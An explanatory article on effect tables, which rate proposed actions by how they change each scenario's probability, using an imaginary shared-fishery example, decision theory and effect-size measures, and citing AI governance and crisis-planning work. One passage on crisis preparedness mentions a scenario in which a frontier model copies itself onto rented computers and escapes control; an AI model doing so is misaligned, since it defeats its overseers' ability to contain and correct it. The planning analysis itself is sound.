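# Rating proposed actions by how they change the probability of each scenario

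## What the table contains and how it differs from similar tables

Planners often prepare for an uncertain future by writing a few scenarios, each describing one way things could turn out. They commonly then ask how a plan would fare in each scenario, but they can also ask how much a proposed action would raise or lower each scenario's probability. An effect table records the answers to this second question, with actions as rows and scenarios as columns, and a decision maker can use it to rank the actions.

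The practice has no single founding text and no standard name. The table's columns come from scenario planning, which *Scenario-based portfolio model for building robust and proactive strategies* (Vilkkumaa, Liesiö and colleagues, 2018) traces back to military planning after the Second World War. The rules for combining probabilities with values come from decision theory, and the habit of asking how one event changes the probability of another comes from cross-impact analysis. The closest formal statement of the whole practice is probably the 2018 paper's model, in which a company's own choices shift the probabilities of its scenarios. Vilkkumaa and colleagues claimed only that it was, "to our knowledge", the first model for choosing sets of actions when the probabilities depend on the choice and are not known exactly.

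### Scenarios and actions

The word "scenario" has no agreed meaning. Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, complain that scholars keep responding to the confusion with new definitions, and they propose a shared one assembled from parts of the old ones. For an effect table, planners must settle what a scenario contains before they rate any action, and this order matters more than the exact wording of the definition. Vilkkumaa and colleagues adopt this rule in their model, where an action can change a scenario's probability but not what happens in it.

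IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, defines scenarios differently, as representations of possible futures that can include "alternative policy or management options". That definition works for comparing policies but not for an effect table, because an action that is already part of a scenario raises the scenario's probability by definition, so the rating would carry no information.

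Planners often arrange their scenarios in a strategy matrix, a grid against which they then consider proposed actions. *Definitions of 12 Essential Futures Tools and the Scenario Planning Framework* describes the usual method, which is to pick two factors that are both important and hard to predict, give each two contrasting outcomes, and treat the four combinations as scenarios. The UK Government Office for Science's *Scenarios*, a worksheet for policymakers, takes a group through the same 2x2 method. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, used such a matrix for the future of global AI governance (OECD 2024). Its two factors were "safety and responsibility" and "inclusion and access", and the resulting scenarios were an ideal future with both, a worst case with neither, and two in which the world pursues one at the expense of the other.

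An action proposal is a specific step that someone could take, compared with a stated alternative. "Protect the fishery" is too vague to rate because it doesn't specify a step or who would take it. "The government pays for joint catch monitoring" is better, but its effect still depends on what the government would do otherwise, which might be nothing or buying patrol boats with the same money. A scenario's baseline probability is its probability if nobody takes the action.

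### A worked example: the shared fishery

Suppose two countries share a fishery and one of them is deciding what to do about it. The example and its numbers are imaginary. The country's planners define four scenarios by whether the fish stock recovers and whether the two countries reach a quota agreement. They consider three actions. Action A is joint monitoring of catches, action B is cutting only the country's own catch, and action C is a trade threat meant to force a treaty. They compare each action with carrying on as before.

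| | S1: stock recovers, agreement | S2: stock recovers, no agreement | S3: stock declines, agreement | S4: stock declines, no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| A: joint monitoring | 44% (+4) | 30% (0) | 18% (−2) | 8% (−2) |
| B: cut own catch alone | 34% (−6) | 42% (+12) | 18% (−2) | 6% (−4) |
| C: trade threat | 46% (+6) | 22% (−8) | 20% (0) | 12% (+2) |

The figures in brackets are changes in probability, in percentage points. In the last cell of row B, for example, the probability goes from 10% to 6%, a fall of 4 points.

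Each row rests on a piece of reasoning:

- **A:** Shared catch figures make a quota deal somewhat easier to reach and to enforce, so a little probability moves out of the two scenarios of decline and into S1.
- **B:** A smaller catch helps the stock, but the neighbour now gets part of the benefit without signing anything, so recovery becomes more likely and agreement less likely.
- **C:** The threat sometimes produces a treaty and sometimes ends the informal restraint that was keeping the stock healthy, so S2 loses probability to S1 and also to S4.

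The zeros are net changes. Joint monitoring leaves S2 at 30%, but it could either have no effect on S2 or shift some probability from S2 to S1 and the same amount from S4 to S2. The table alone is also not enough to determine which action is best, because that also depends on how much the country cares about each outcome.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is known to be true. Someone who learned only that the stock had declined could rule out S1 and S2. The remaining scenarios have a combined baseline probability of 30%, and S3 accounts for 20 percentage points of that, so the conditional probability of an agreement given a decline is 20/30, or about 67%. The rows for A, B and C also look like conditional probabilities (for example, the probability of S1 given that the country starts monitoring), but a planner wants them to show causal effects,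 such as the change that the monitoring itself brings about.

### Why the scenarios must exclude one another and cover everything

Every row of the fishery table adds up to 100% because exactly one of the four scenarios will come about. This requires every possible future to fit exactly one of the descriptions. Vilkkumaa and colleagues assume that it does, and they warn that their recommendations hold only if exactly one of the scenarios comes about.

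Let p₁ to pₙ be the baseline probabilities and q₁ to qₙ the probabilities if someone takes the action. Both lists sum to 1, so the changes q₁ − p₁ to qₙ − pₙ sum to 0. This provides a quick check on any effect table in points. A planner who writes +4 under S1 and leaves the other cells at zero has made a mistake, because the other scenarios must lose 4 points in total.

Suppose the planners add a fifth scenario, "the two countries fall into a trade dispute", and give it 25%. A dispute can accompany a recovery or a decline, with or without an agreement, so the new scenario overlaps with all the others and the total comes to 125%. Scaling the probabilities back to 100% would wrongly lower S1 from 40% to 32%, even though there is no new evidence about the fish. The correct fix is to split each of the four scenarios into a version with a dispute and a version without, which doubles the number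 of columns.

Leaving out a scenario causes a different problem. Suppose the planners omit S4 because they dislike discussing it, and rescale the remaining three columns to 100%. The baseline becomes roughly 44, 33 and 22%, and the row for the trade threat becomes roughly 52, 25 and 23%. The threat now seems mainly to shift probability from recovery without a treaty to recovery with one. The table no longer shows the threat's worst effect, the 2 points it adds to the probability of S4, the worst outcome. This mistake is realistic. Vilkkumaa and colleagues cite an observation from earlier work that scenario teams and executives drift toward scenarios they find attractive and risk dismissing plausible ones that they don't.

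Scenarios written as stories usually need further work before they meet the two conditions. In the fishery, a stock that holds level is neither a recovery nor a decline in the ordinary sense, so the planners have to assign that case to one of the scenarios. They could, for instance, count as "decline" every case in which the stock has not recovered by an agreed date. The OECD matrix would need the same treatment, because a governance system can prioritise safety or inclusion to varying degrees, and intermediate outcomes fall between the four corners. Anyone putting probabilities on the grid would first have to divide each axis at a stated point.

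The case study in which Vilkkumaa and colleagues applied their model shows how much the assumption can leave out. The participants named five uncertainties with three possible outcomes each, which makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and developed three of those into scenarios. In the model's calculations, these three are the only possible futures. A column for "anything else" would formally cover the remaining futures, but it is hard to see how anyone would rate an action's effect on a future that nobody has described.

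### Performance tables

A performance table is the easiest table to mistake for an effect table because it also has actions as rows and scenarios as columns, but each cell records how well the action would do if the scenario came about. Officials assess this when they "wind-tunnel" a policy. In the UK government worksheet *Policy Stress-testing*, a group goes through a set of scenarios, introduces or creates the policy options, and tests them against all the scenarios.

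The two kinds of cell can differ a great deal for the same action. Joint monitoring might earn its highest performance score under S3, where the countries have an agreement but the stock is falling anyway, because the catch records would show whose boats are exceeding the quota. In the effect table the same cell is −2, which means that monitoring makes S3 slightly less likely.

One analysis of AI governance, published on an online forum, compares how well three global strategies would perform: cooperative development under national and international rules, a race by the United States and its allies to a strategic advantage, and a global moratorium on frontier AI. A heat map shows the preferred strategy for each combination of two conditions, how hard it is to align powerful AI with human aims and how soon such AI arrives. Cooperation does best when there is plenty of time. The race does better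 when alignment is easy and powerful AI is less than five years away, and the moratorium is favoured when alignment is very hard and time is short or moderate. To isolate the two conditions, the analysis assumes that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader starts out roughly indifferent between them.

Alignment difficulty and arrival time are fixed in the heat map. According to the accompanying text, though, starting the race too early in a world with long timelines could shorten those timelines. The heat map has no cell for this kind of effect on which scenario comes about.

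The case study by Vilkkumaa and colleagues is valuable because it contains judgements of both how actions would perform in each scenario and how some of the same actions would change the scenarios' probabilities. In autumn 2015, a group of Nordic steel and engineering companies was planning a shared platform for tracking steel from raw material to finished construction. Research leaders from the companies wrote three scenarios for 2030, named "Internet havens", "Fast transition" and "Stuck in tar", and listed 23 possible actions. They made a performance table by scoring every action from 0 to 100 in every scenario. They also picked seven actions that might noticeably shift the scenarios' probabilities, and agreed on a few comparative statements about those shifts. For example, they judged that if the companies pursued partnering, "Fast transition" would be at least twice as probable as "Stuck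 in tar".

The second set of judgements changed the recommendations in a way that a performance table alone could not. When the model treated the scenario probabilities as independent of the actions, and the companies could choose at most nine to eleven actions, some of the recommended sets included developing the platform for particular sectors. When the model let the actions change the probabilities, none of those sets included it. Sector-focused development was a good choice for the "Stuck in tar" scenario, but other worthwhile actions, such as work on information security, made that scenario less probable.

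### Tables that rate scenarios by risk

In another kind of table, the rows are scenarios and the columns are things that could go wrong. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe four courses the world's response to advanced AI could take, and rate each one low, mid or high on four dangers: loss of control over AI, misuse, war between great powers, and the lock-in of a bad regime. They rate a US national project to build superintelligence high on every danger except misuse, and an internationally coordinated halt low on every danger except lock-in, which they rate mid.

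These ratings describe how dangerous each future would be. A planner needs such judgements, in addition to an effect table, to decide whether a shift from one scenario to another is welcome, but the ratings table lists no actions, so it can't show an action's effect. The planner also couldn't simply assign a probability to each of the four rows, because the scenarios don't exclude one another. Barnett and Scher call them illustrative and expect reality to involve some mix of them. They also use the halt both as a scenario and as the strategy they favour. This is reasonable in a research agenda, but "pursue a halt" would be a poor row in an effect table with "halt" as one of its columns.

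A second table by Barnett and Scher is more similar to an effect table. It has a row for each research question and a column for each scenario, and marks how helpful each question is for that scenario. "Helpful" could mean helping to bring a scenario about or helping once it has begun. For a halt, working out how to get different actors to support an off switch for AI would help in the first way, and working out how to monitor computing power during the halt would help in the second. An effect table records only the first kind of help.

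### Tables of the capabilities that scenarios call for

Crisis planners instead ask what a government must be able to do when a scenario occurs. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses a table that pairs each of 65 government capabilities with each of 28 AI-related crisis scenarios. Each capability combines a function with a target, such as containing an AI model that is already in use. In a pilot, the team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities. For each cell, the raters answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could deploy it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then scored the capability's effectiveness and drawbacks on three-point scales.

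All these ratings assume that the crisis has already begun. In a scenario where a frontier model copies itself onto rented computers, for example, the raters judge whether the power to shut those computers down would change the course of events. They would need a separate rating to judge whether a government known to hold that power would make the escape less likely in the first place. In the pilot, responding to some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. Mengesha and colleagues treat their pilot results as illustrative, since no capability had more than two ratings per scenario.

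The scenarios in this table can't divide 100% probability among them. The team chose them for variety, and a cyberattack and a loss of control could both happen in the same year, or neither could. Mengesha and colleagues leave probabilities out on purpose, because experts disagree by orders of magnitude about when advanced AI will arrive. They acknowledge that the mix of scenarios then acts as the weighting, so a collection with many cyber scenarios will favour capabilities that help against cyberattacks. Vilkkumaa and colleagues repeat an older argument by Bunn and Salo that any scenario exercise meant to guide a choice contains some judgement about relative likelihood, even when its makers try to avoid one. This argument weakens the case for refusing to write probabilities down, though it doesn't make anyone's probabilities accurate.

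## Whether an action can change which scenario comes about

An effect table is useful only if the actor has some influence over which scenario comes about. Many scenario planners assume the opposite. They build scenarios from forces their organisation can't control, such as world markets or other countries' politics, and then ask how their options would do in each one. Vilkkumaa and colleagues say that scenarios are usually defined this way. Crawford notes in *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology* that the shared definition Spaniol and Rowland assembled also refers to external forces.

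### Scenarios built from outside forces

This approach lets planners test any policy against the same scenarios. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for AI and deliberately leaves out any policy intervention by the UK government. If one of the five included a new British AI law, officials couldn't use that scenario to compare outcomes with and without the law.

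Robust decision making, a method RAND Corporation researchers developed for choosing under deep uncertainty, makes the same separation explicit. Analysts list the uncertainties outside the decision maker's control separately from the levers (the actions available). They then run many combinations of the two through a model and look for strategies that do tolerably well in most of them. A common measure here is regret, which Vilkkumaa and colleagues define as the gap between a strategy's value in a scenario and that of the best strategy in the same scenario. Analysts calculate regret one scenario at a time, so it doesn't reflect whether a strategy makes a bad scenario less likely.

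If the scenarios are purely external, every cell in an effect table is zero. Suppose the fishery planners had defined their scenarios only by whether the sea warms by one degree before 2040. Joint monitoring, a smaller catch and a trade threat do not affect the sea's temperature, so the actions would all tie. The planners would still learn something from a performance table, because a smaller catch might matter much more in a warmer sea.

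Most sets of scenarios mix the two kinds of uncertainty. If the planners crossed warming with a quota agreement and put the probability of warming at 60%, the two warming scenarios would have to add up to 60% in every row, whatever the country did. An action that adds 3 points to "warming, agreement" must take 3 points from "warming, no agreement". The changes must therefore sum to zero across the two warming scenarios and also across the two without warming, which is a stricter check than requiring them to sum to zero across the whole row.

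*AI Scenarios 2030* has a similar structure. It groups its scenarios by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off, which British officials probably can't influence much. They may have more influence over which scenario within a group comes about. If progress continues, the outcome could be "Augmented Growth", where people stay involved in most tasks and many new roles appear, or "Transformation Economy", where AI displaces many workers and the profits go largely overseas. An effect table for a British policy would mostly show probability moving between those two columns. Before making the table, officials would have to redefine the scenarios, because the Government Office for Science says that they are not mutually exclusive and that one could turn into another.

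The Office says that more positive futures are possible "with the right intervention", so it doesn't claim that these futures are beyond British influence. Leaving policy out of the scenarios makes them suitable for testing and would also make them a reasonable basis for baseline probabilities.

Convergence Analysis, a research group working on AI governance, points out that a force outside one actor's control may be within another's. Crawford sorts organisations by how much control they think they have. Passive organisations ignore their surroundings, reactive ones adapt to changes after they happen, and preactive ones adapt in advance, for example by buying insurance. Proactive organisations try to bring changes about, and reflexive ones think that they and their surroundings influence each other. Only proactive and reflexive organisations have a use for an effect table. Crawford adds that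 some planning exercises failed because the scenario team held one of these views and the decision makers held another, so nobody acted on the results.

### Options that are better in every column

Decision theorists have a precise version of the external approach. In the framework that the statistician L. J. Savage published in 1954, the rows of a table are acts and the columns are states of the world. Johanna Thoma, whose introduction to decision theory uses the same layout, describes the states as conditions outside the agent's control. Savage gives each act an expected value by multiplying its value in each state by the probability of that state and adding up the results:

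EV(A) = v(A, S₁) × P(S₁) + … + v(A, Sₙ) × P(Sₙ)

The probabilities P(S₁) to P(Sₙ) are the same for every act. This is reasonable when someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella, because the umbrella has no effect on the rain.

The formula implies the dominance principle, under which one act is better than another if it has a better result in every state. Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* gives an example where this goes wrong. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass the exam and also if he is going to fail, so he shouldn't study. He overlooks that studying affects whether he passes. Savage knew about this limitation and required the acts and states to be independent of each other.

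Richard Jeffrey discussed a more serious case in the section "Dominance, and a Fallacy" of *The Logic of Decision*, first published in 1965. A country is deciding whether to arm itself with nuclear weapons, and its rival will make the same choice. War is worse if both sides have the weapons. Peace is worse too, partly because of the risk of accidents. The table below uses Titelbaum's figures for the example, with probabilities that a believer in deterrence might assign.

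| | War | Peace | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 (probability 10%) | 0 (probability 90%) | −10 |
| Disarm | −50 (probability 80%) | 50 (probability 20%) | −30 |

Disarming is better by 50 in both columns, but it has the lower expected value. Disarming gives 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 50 = −30, while arming gives 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10. The values form a performance table, and someone who saw only that table would choose to disarm. That person would lack the effect table, which comes from the probabilities. Arming lowers the probability of war by 70 percentage points compared with disarming.

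The effect has to be large to reverse the choice. Let p be the probability of war if the country arms and q the probability if it disarms. Arming is worth −100p and disarming 50 − 100q, so arming is better only if q − p is more than 0.5. If deterrence reduced the probability of war from 50% to 10%, a fall of 40 points, disarming would still be better (0 against −10). An advantage in every column is therefore some evidence for an action, but the planner has to compare it with how much the action changes the probabilities and how much the scenarios differ in value.

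Jeffrey claimed only that the argument for disarming needs an extra premise, not that countries should arm. The blog post *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011) quotes the premise from his book: "the probabilities of the conditions are the same, no matter which act is performed". A supporter of disarmament could defend that premise by accepting that the weapons deter deliberate attacks but arguing that they make accidental war more likely by the same amount. The two sides would then disagree about the net change in the probability of war, which an effect table records.

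Jeffrey's solution was to let each act have its own probabilities. He replaced P(Sᵢ) in Savage's formula with P(Sᵢ | A), the probability of the state given the act. When the acts and states are independent, the two formulas give the same answer. (A conditional probability can also reflect a correlation that the act doesn't cause, which is a separate problem.)

Another solution is to keep Savage's formula and choose better states. In *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Skyrms observes that Savage's theory gives the right answers if the states lie outside the causal influence of the acts. For the arms decision, the states could describe how the rival would respond to either choice. One set of probabilities that fits the deterrence example is:

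| | War either way (10%) | War only if the country disarms (70%) | Peace either way (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | −50 | 50 |

The expected values are again −10 and −30, but disarming is no longer better in every column. The decision doesn't change these states, so the dominance principle would be safe to use here. However, the columns no longer describe futures. "War only if the country disarms" describes a hidden fact about the rival, which nobody could confirm by watching what happened, because the country can take only one of the two options. Jeffrey also doubted that people could always find independent states. Planners who already have written scenarios will usually find it more natural to keep the futures as columns and let the probabilities differ between rows.

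### Fixed contents and movable probabilities

In the 2018 portfolio model, actions can change how likely a scenario is but not what it contains, which places the model between the external approach and full control over the future. Vilkkumaa and colleagues give the example of a smartphone operating system becoming the industry standard. A major manufacturer can make this more likely by investing heavily in the system, without changing what it means for the system to be the standard.

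In a later chapter called *Decision*, Jeffrey explains that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern treated choosing an option as adopting a probability distribution over the states. Each row of an effect table is such a distribution, so choosing joint monitoring in the fishery would mean replacing the baseline row with row A. Jeffrey also notes that someone can prefer a sunny day to a rainy one while knowing they can't affect the weather. Planners can likewise care a great deal about a scenario that none of their actions would make more or less likely.

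The assumption of fixed contents is harder to defend when an action changes what a scenario would be like. In the fishery, the trade threat raises the probability of S1 (recovery with an agreement) from 40% to 46%. But an agreement that a neighbour signs under threat may not last as long as one signed willingly. The planners could split S1 according to whether the agreement would survive a change of government. Suppose the baseline of 40% consists of 34% for a lasting agreement and 6% for a fragile one, and the threat changes these to 28% and 18%. The change of +6 in the original table then combines a change of −6 for the lasting agreement with +12 for the fragile one. If the country mainly wanted a lasting agreement, the threat would make that outcome less likely.

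How the planners split the scenario matters. When people care how they reach an outcome, such as whether they earn $1,000 by working or by stealing, Jeffrey's general method is to divide the outcome into one version for each way of reaching it. This always works mathematically, but it would ruin an effect table, because a scenario such as "recovery with an agreement, after a trade threat" already contains the action. Splitting by a feature of the result, such as how long the agreement would last, avoids the problem because the agreement could be lasting or fragile under any of the actions.

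Splitting a scenario is more useful when an action changes the scenario so much that planners would value it differently or give different scores to other actions within it. Smaller differences, such as the benefit of having catch records in S3, can stay in the performance table.

Some actors are too small to have a noticeable effect. If the fishery planners worked for a village cooperative that lands 0.5% of the total catch, stopping fishing altogether might raise the probability that the whole stock recovers by only a tiny fraction of a point. If they rounded to whole points, all their cells would be zero, as they were for sea temperature, but for a different reason. A very small change can still be worth something when the stakes are high. For example, a rise of 0.01 points in the probability of an outcome worth $1 billion has an expected value of $100,000. However, it's doubtful that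 anyone could tell a change of 0.01 points from no change at all, or from a change of 0.001 points, which would be worth a tenth as much.

The cooperative has better options than filling the table with guesses. It could use a performance table and prepare for whatever the two governments do. It could also rate a joint action, such as all the region's cooperatives lobbying for monitoring, though it would have to judge separately how much its participation contributes. Or it could write scenarios about the local bay, where its catch matters more. The companies in the steel case study were better able to influence which scenario came about. Vilkkumaa and colleagues justify letting the companies' actions affect the scenario probabilities by noting that the planned platform would be one of the first on its market.

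### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

Even planners who accept that actions can influence scenarios may object to assigning probabilities to those scenarios. The main schools of scenario planning have long differed on this. Crawford describes the intuitive logics school as based on plausibility and the French school (La Prospective) as based on preference, while a third group of methods, which includes cross-impact analysis, is based on probability.

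Vilkkumaa and colleagues collect several objections from earlier authors to assigning probabilities to scenarios. One is that people are overconfident when they estimate probabilities. Another is that a group has to agree on a single number even when its members disagree. If half of them give a scenario 10% and the other half 60%, the average is 35%, which nobody believes. Critics also say that probabilities filter out information about weaknesses and opportunities. A plan that fails completely in a scenario with a 5% probability can have an excellent average, and readers who see only the average won't learn about the weakness. Finally, some authors equate estimating probabilities with forecasting, which scenario planning was supposed to replace.

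*AI Scenarios 2030* follows the critics. The Government Office for Science calls its scenarios tools for exploring uncertainty and "not predictions", and it places estimates of their likelihood outside the report's scope. It argues that calculating probabilities can resolve risk but not deep uncertainty. How it developed the original set in 2023 also makes any simple weighting unreliable. The team combined two extreme outcomes for each of five factors, which gave 32 combinations, and removed the implausible ones to leave 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. Giving each of the five a probability of 20% would treat a selection made for variety as evidence of likelihood.

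Bunn and Salo's reply, mentioned in the previous section, is that choosing a strategy involves a judgement about likelihood anyway. Suppose one plan scores 80 in a good scenario and 20 in a bad one, and a second plan scores 50 in both. If p is the probability of the good scenario, the first plan has the higher expected score only when 80p + 20(1 − p) is more than 50, which means p must be above 50%. Someone who picks the first plan because they expect it to do better on average has therefore assumed that p is above 50%, even if they never write it down. Convergence Analysis, which recommends scenario planning because AI forecasts are unreliable, reaches much the same conclusion: when a strategy works in only some scenarios, planners still have to decide whether those scenarios are more likely than the others.

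This reply doesn't work against every way of choosing. A cautious planner could pick the second plan because its worst score is 50 rather than 20, without any view about p. But the planner must still decide which scenarios to include, and a single disastrous scenario can change which plan has the best worst score. Calling a scenario too implausible to include is a rough judgement of likelihood, and the Government Office for Science made such judgements when it cut 32 combinations to 13. Its findings contain other judgements of this kind, including that global competition over AI will continue, which seems to count somewhat against "Augmented Growth", the scenario with the international standards.

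Millett worries that when such judgements are left unstated, people drift towards attractive scenarios. They can be just as biased when they choose a number, but a written probability gives colleagues something specific to challenge. This seems to be the better argument for stating probabilities, because it doesn't depend on anyone being a good forecaster.

The objection about forced agreement is easier to answer, because planners don't have to settle on exact figures. Vilkkumaa and colleagues let decision makers state only as much as they are willing to, such as a range or a comparison between two scenarios. The group split between 10% and 60% could enter that whole range and see whether the disagreement affects the choice. If the decision makers state nothing at all, the model keeps every set of actions that no other set outperforms across the scenarios.

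A planner who says nothing about probabilities can rule out far fewer actions when actions influence the scenarios, which is also when an effect table would be most useful. If every action faces the same unknown probabilities, an action that is better in every column is better overall. If the probabilities could differ between actions in unknown ways, one action is certain to be at least as good as another only when its worst result is at least as good as the other's best. In Jeffrey's example, the worst result of disarming is −50 and the best result of arming is 0, so neither option is certain to be better.

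*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and human researchers revised, advises planners to focus on plausible and consequential scenarios instead of debating precise probabilities. It compares this with defence planning, in which a conflict over Taiwan deserves a full plan even if officials think it unlikely. This is sensible advice about preparing for a scenario, but planners who want to prevent one need to know whether an action would change its probability. Sarma and colleagues note that a forecast of 20% for some event gives little indication of whether a particular action would change the figure, and they recommend asking how forecasts differ under different decisions.

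Planners who distrust forecasts could state only the changes in probability. If the value of each scenario doesn't depend on the action, the gain from an action is the sum of each scenario's change in probability multiplied by its value, and the baseline probabilities cancel out. The fishery planners could then compare joint monitoring with carrying on as before using the changes of +4, 0, −2 and −2 points, without agreeing that S1 starts at 40%. The baseline still limits which changes are possible, since the trade threat can take 8 points from S2 only if S2 starts at 8% or more.

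## How to express the size of an effect

In the fishery table, action B (cutting the country's own catch) lowers the probability of S4, decline without an agreement, from 10% to 6%. It raises the probability of S2, recovery without an agreement, from 30% to 42%. The change in S2's probability is three times as large in percentage points, but the two effects are equal in relative terms because each is 40% of the scenario's starting probability.

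### Five measures of the same change

Let p be a scenario's baseline probability and q its probability if someone takes the action. The odds of a scenario are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 10% means odds of 10 to 90, or about 0.11.

| Measure | Formula | S4: 10% → 6% | S2: 30% → 42% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in points | 100 × (q − p) | −4 | +12 |
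| Relative change | (q − p) / p | −40% | +40% |
| Probability ratio | q / p | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Odds ratio | [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)] | 0.57 | 1.69 |
| Change in log-odds | natural logarithm of the odds ratio | −0.55 | +0.52 |

The relative change is the probability ratio minus 1, so either can be calculated from the other. The logarithm of the odds ratio is 0 when the action has no effect and negative when the action makes the scenario less likely. In log-odds, the effect on S4 is slightly larger than the effect on S2.

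The measures can rank actions differently only when the starting probabilities differ. Within one column, every action starts from the same p and all five measures rise with q, so they rank the actions the same way. Medical researchers lose this guarantee when they compare treatments indirectly, for example by setting the results of separate trials side by side. *Rank reversal in indirect comparisons* (Norton, Miller and colleagues, 2012) shows that the risk ratio, the risk difference and the odds ratio can then rank the same treatments very differently.

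Planners could have the same problem if separate teams rated separate actions. Suppose one team puts the baseline of S4 at 10% and expects joint monitoring to lower it to 8%, while another puts the baseline at 20% and expects a catch cut to lower it to 17%. The catch cut has the larger effect in percentage points (3 against 2), but monitoring has the larger relative effect (20% against 15%). The teams need to agree on a baseline before anyone compares their ratings.

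### Which measure suits which question

Points are the right measure for calculating what an action is worth, since the baseline probabilities cancel out. They also add up across scenarios. The probability of ending without an agreement is the sum of S2 and S4, and action B changes it by +12 − 4 = +8 points, from 40% to 48%. This is a relative change of +20%, which can't be found by adding the relative changes of +40% and −40%. Sprenger (2017), in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, proves that only differences have this advantage among measures that compare an outcome's probability with and without the cause. His proof requires that adding a second, mutually exclusive outcome to the first increases the measured effect exactly when the cause makes the second more likely.

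Sprenger also objects that ratios stay the same when an irrelevant outcome is added to the effect. By the ratio measure, a painkiller has as large an effect on "the headache goes and cholesterol falls" as on "the headache goes", even if it does nothing for cholesterol. This property can be useful to scenario planners. If they split S4 into two equal halves by an unrelated uncertainty, such as who wins an election, the −4 becomes −2 for each half, while both ratios stay at 0.6. The effect in a cell can therefore look small in points merely because the planners divided the future into many scenarios.

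A ratio is more useful when the baseline is in doubt. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for medical researchers, notes that relative effects are generally more stable than absolute ones across different baseline risks. If the fishery planners learned that the baseline probability of S4 was really 15%, they could keep the ratio of 0.6 and expect 9%, or keep the fall of 4 points and expect 11%. The medical pattern supports keeping the ratio, though it comes from trials on patients and may not hold for treaties.

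When an action cannot affect part of the baseline risk, the ratio changes with how much of that part is counted. *Choosing a sensible contrast makes “prevalence bias” irrelevant in screening colonoscopy trials* discusses a trial that compared people invited to bowel cancer screening with people who received usual care. Some participants may already have had cancer at the start. Depending on how many of these cases an analyst excludes, the risk ratio after ten years varies between 0.48 and 0.82, but the risk difference stays the same. In the fishery, suppose that 5 of S4's 10 percentage points come from damage to the spawning grounds that no catch policy can repair. Action B then reduces the rest from 5% to 1%. This is a fall of 80% instead of 40%, but it is still 4 percentage points.

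Both points and ratios can produce impossible results when planners apply them to a new baseline. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, gives the example of a 10-point fall applied to an initial risk of 7%, which gives −3%. A ratio produces a probability above 100% if it exceeds 1/p, where p is the baseline probability, so S2's ratio of 1.4 would turn a baseline of 80% into 112%. An odds ratio always produces a probability between 0% and 100%. S2's odds ratio of 1.69 takes a baseline of 80% to about 87% and a baseline of 1% to about 1.7%.

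However, people misread odds ratios. Someone who took 1.69 for a probability ratio would think action B makes S2 69% more likely, when the correct figure is 40%. Cochrane warns that this mistake is common in published medical reports and always exaggerates the effect. Odds are convenient for calculation, but planners should convert the result back to probabilities before putting it in a table.

Relative measures also depend on whether a planner counts a scenario happening or not happening. The probabilities of S2 and S4 each change by 40%, but the probability that S2 doesn't happen falls from 70% to 58%, or by 17%, and the probability that S4 doesn't happen rises from 90% to 94%, or by about 4%. In percentage points, each effect stays the same size and only its sign changes. *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions* reports a case study of COVID-19 treatment in which the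 relative risk of death and the relative risk of survival led to opposite conclusions about which patients benefited more. Cochrane's rule of thumb is to count the less common outcome, which for most columns of an effect table is the scenario happening.

### The same number of points at 1% and at 50%

A rise of 2 percentage points can take a scenario from 1% to 3% or from 50% to 52%. The two changes are worth the same if the same amount is at stake, but the first triples the scenario's probability, while the second makes the scenario only 4% more likely than before. In log-odds, the first change is about 14 times as large (1.12 against 0.08), so a rater should have much better reasons before recording it.

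The starting probability also limits how far a scenario's probability can fall. A scenario at 1% can lose at most 1 percentage point, and only if the action makes it impossible. A scenario at 50% loses the same amount if the action removes a fiftieth of its probability.

The choice of measure influences how people react to the same effect. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk* describes earlier findings that clinicians are more inclined to prescribe a drug that cuts the relative risk of death by 50% than one that cuts the risk from 2% to 1%. Reporting guidelines for trials call for both relative and absolute figures, but according to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, reviews have found that only 8% to 20% of trials give both. An effect table can easily avoid the problem by showing the probabilities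 before and after the action. A cell containing "10% → 6%" lets the reader work out all five measures, whereas "−4" or "−40%" gives only part of the information.

### Why no action can raise every scenario

The changes in points in each row sum to zero, so a row marked "raises" in every column can't be right. Whoever filled it in may have meant that the action improves the outcome in every scenario. For example, reliable catch records might help the country whether or not the stock recovers or a treaty is signed. That is a sensible judgement, but it belongs in a performance table.

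A missing scenario could also explain the row. For example, an action might lower the probability of S4 by 6 points and raise that of each of the other three scenarios by 2. If the planners left S4 out, +2 would be correct in every remaining cell, and they would need to add the missing column. Similarly, an action might lower the probability of every disaster on a list. The probability moves to futures in which none of the disasters happens, and these need a column too.

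The probabilities in overlapping columns can also rise together. Joint monitoring raises the probability of recovery from 70% to 74% and the probability of an agreement from 60% to 62%. These figures are consistent because S1 counts towards both outcomes.

Ratios have to pass a similar test. Multiplying each baseline probability by its ratio gives the new probability, so the products must sum to 1. For action B:

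0.4 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 1.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 1

The ratios can't all be above 1, but it's hard to tell by eye whether a given set is consistent. Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross‐impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, give an example in which seemingly reasonable ratios between pairs of events imply probabilities that sum to 1.014 instead of 1. They still prefer to ask experts for ratios, citing evidence that people are better at judging relative magnitudes than at giving numerical values. Planners who follow this advice should convert the answers into probabilities and show the experts the sum.

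### Plus and minus marks

Raters who don't want to give numbers often use marks or phrases such as "slightly raises". In plain marks, the fishery table looks like this:

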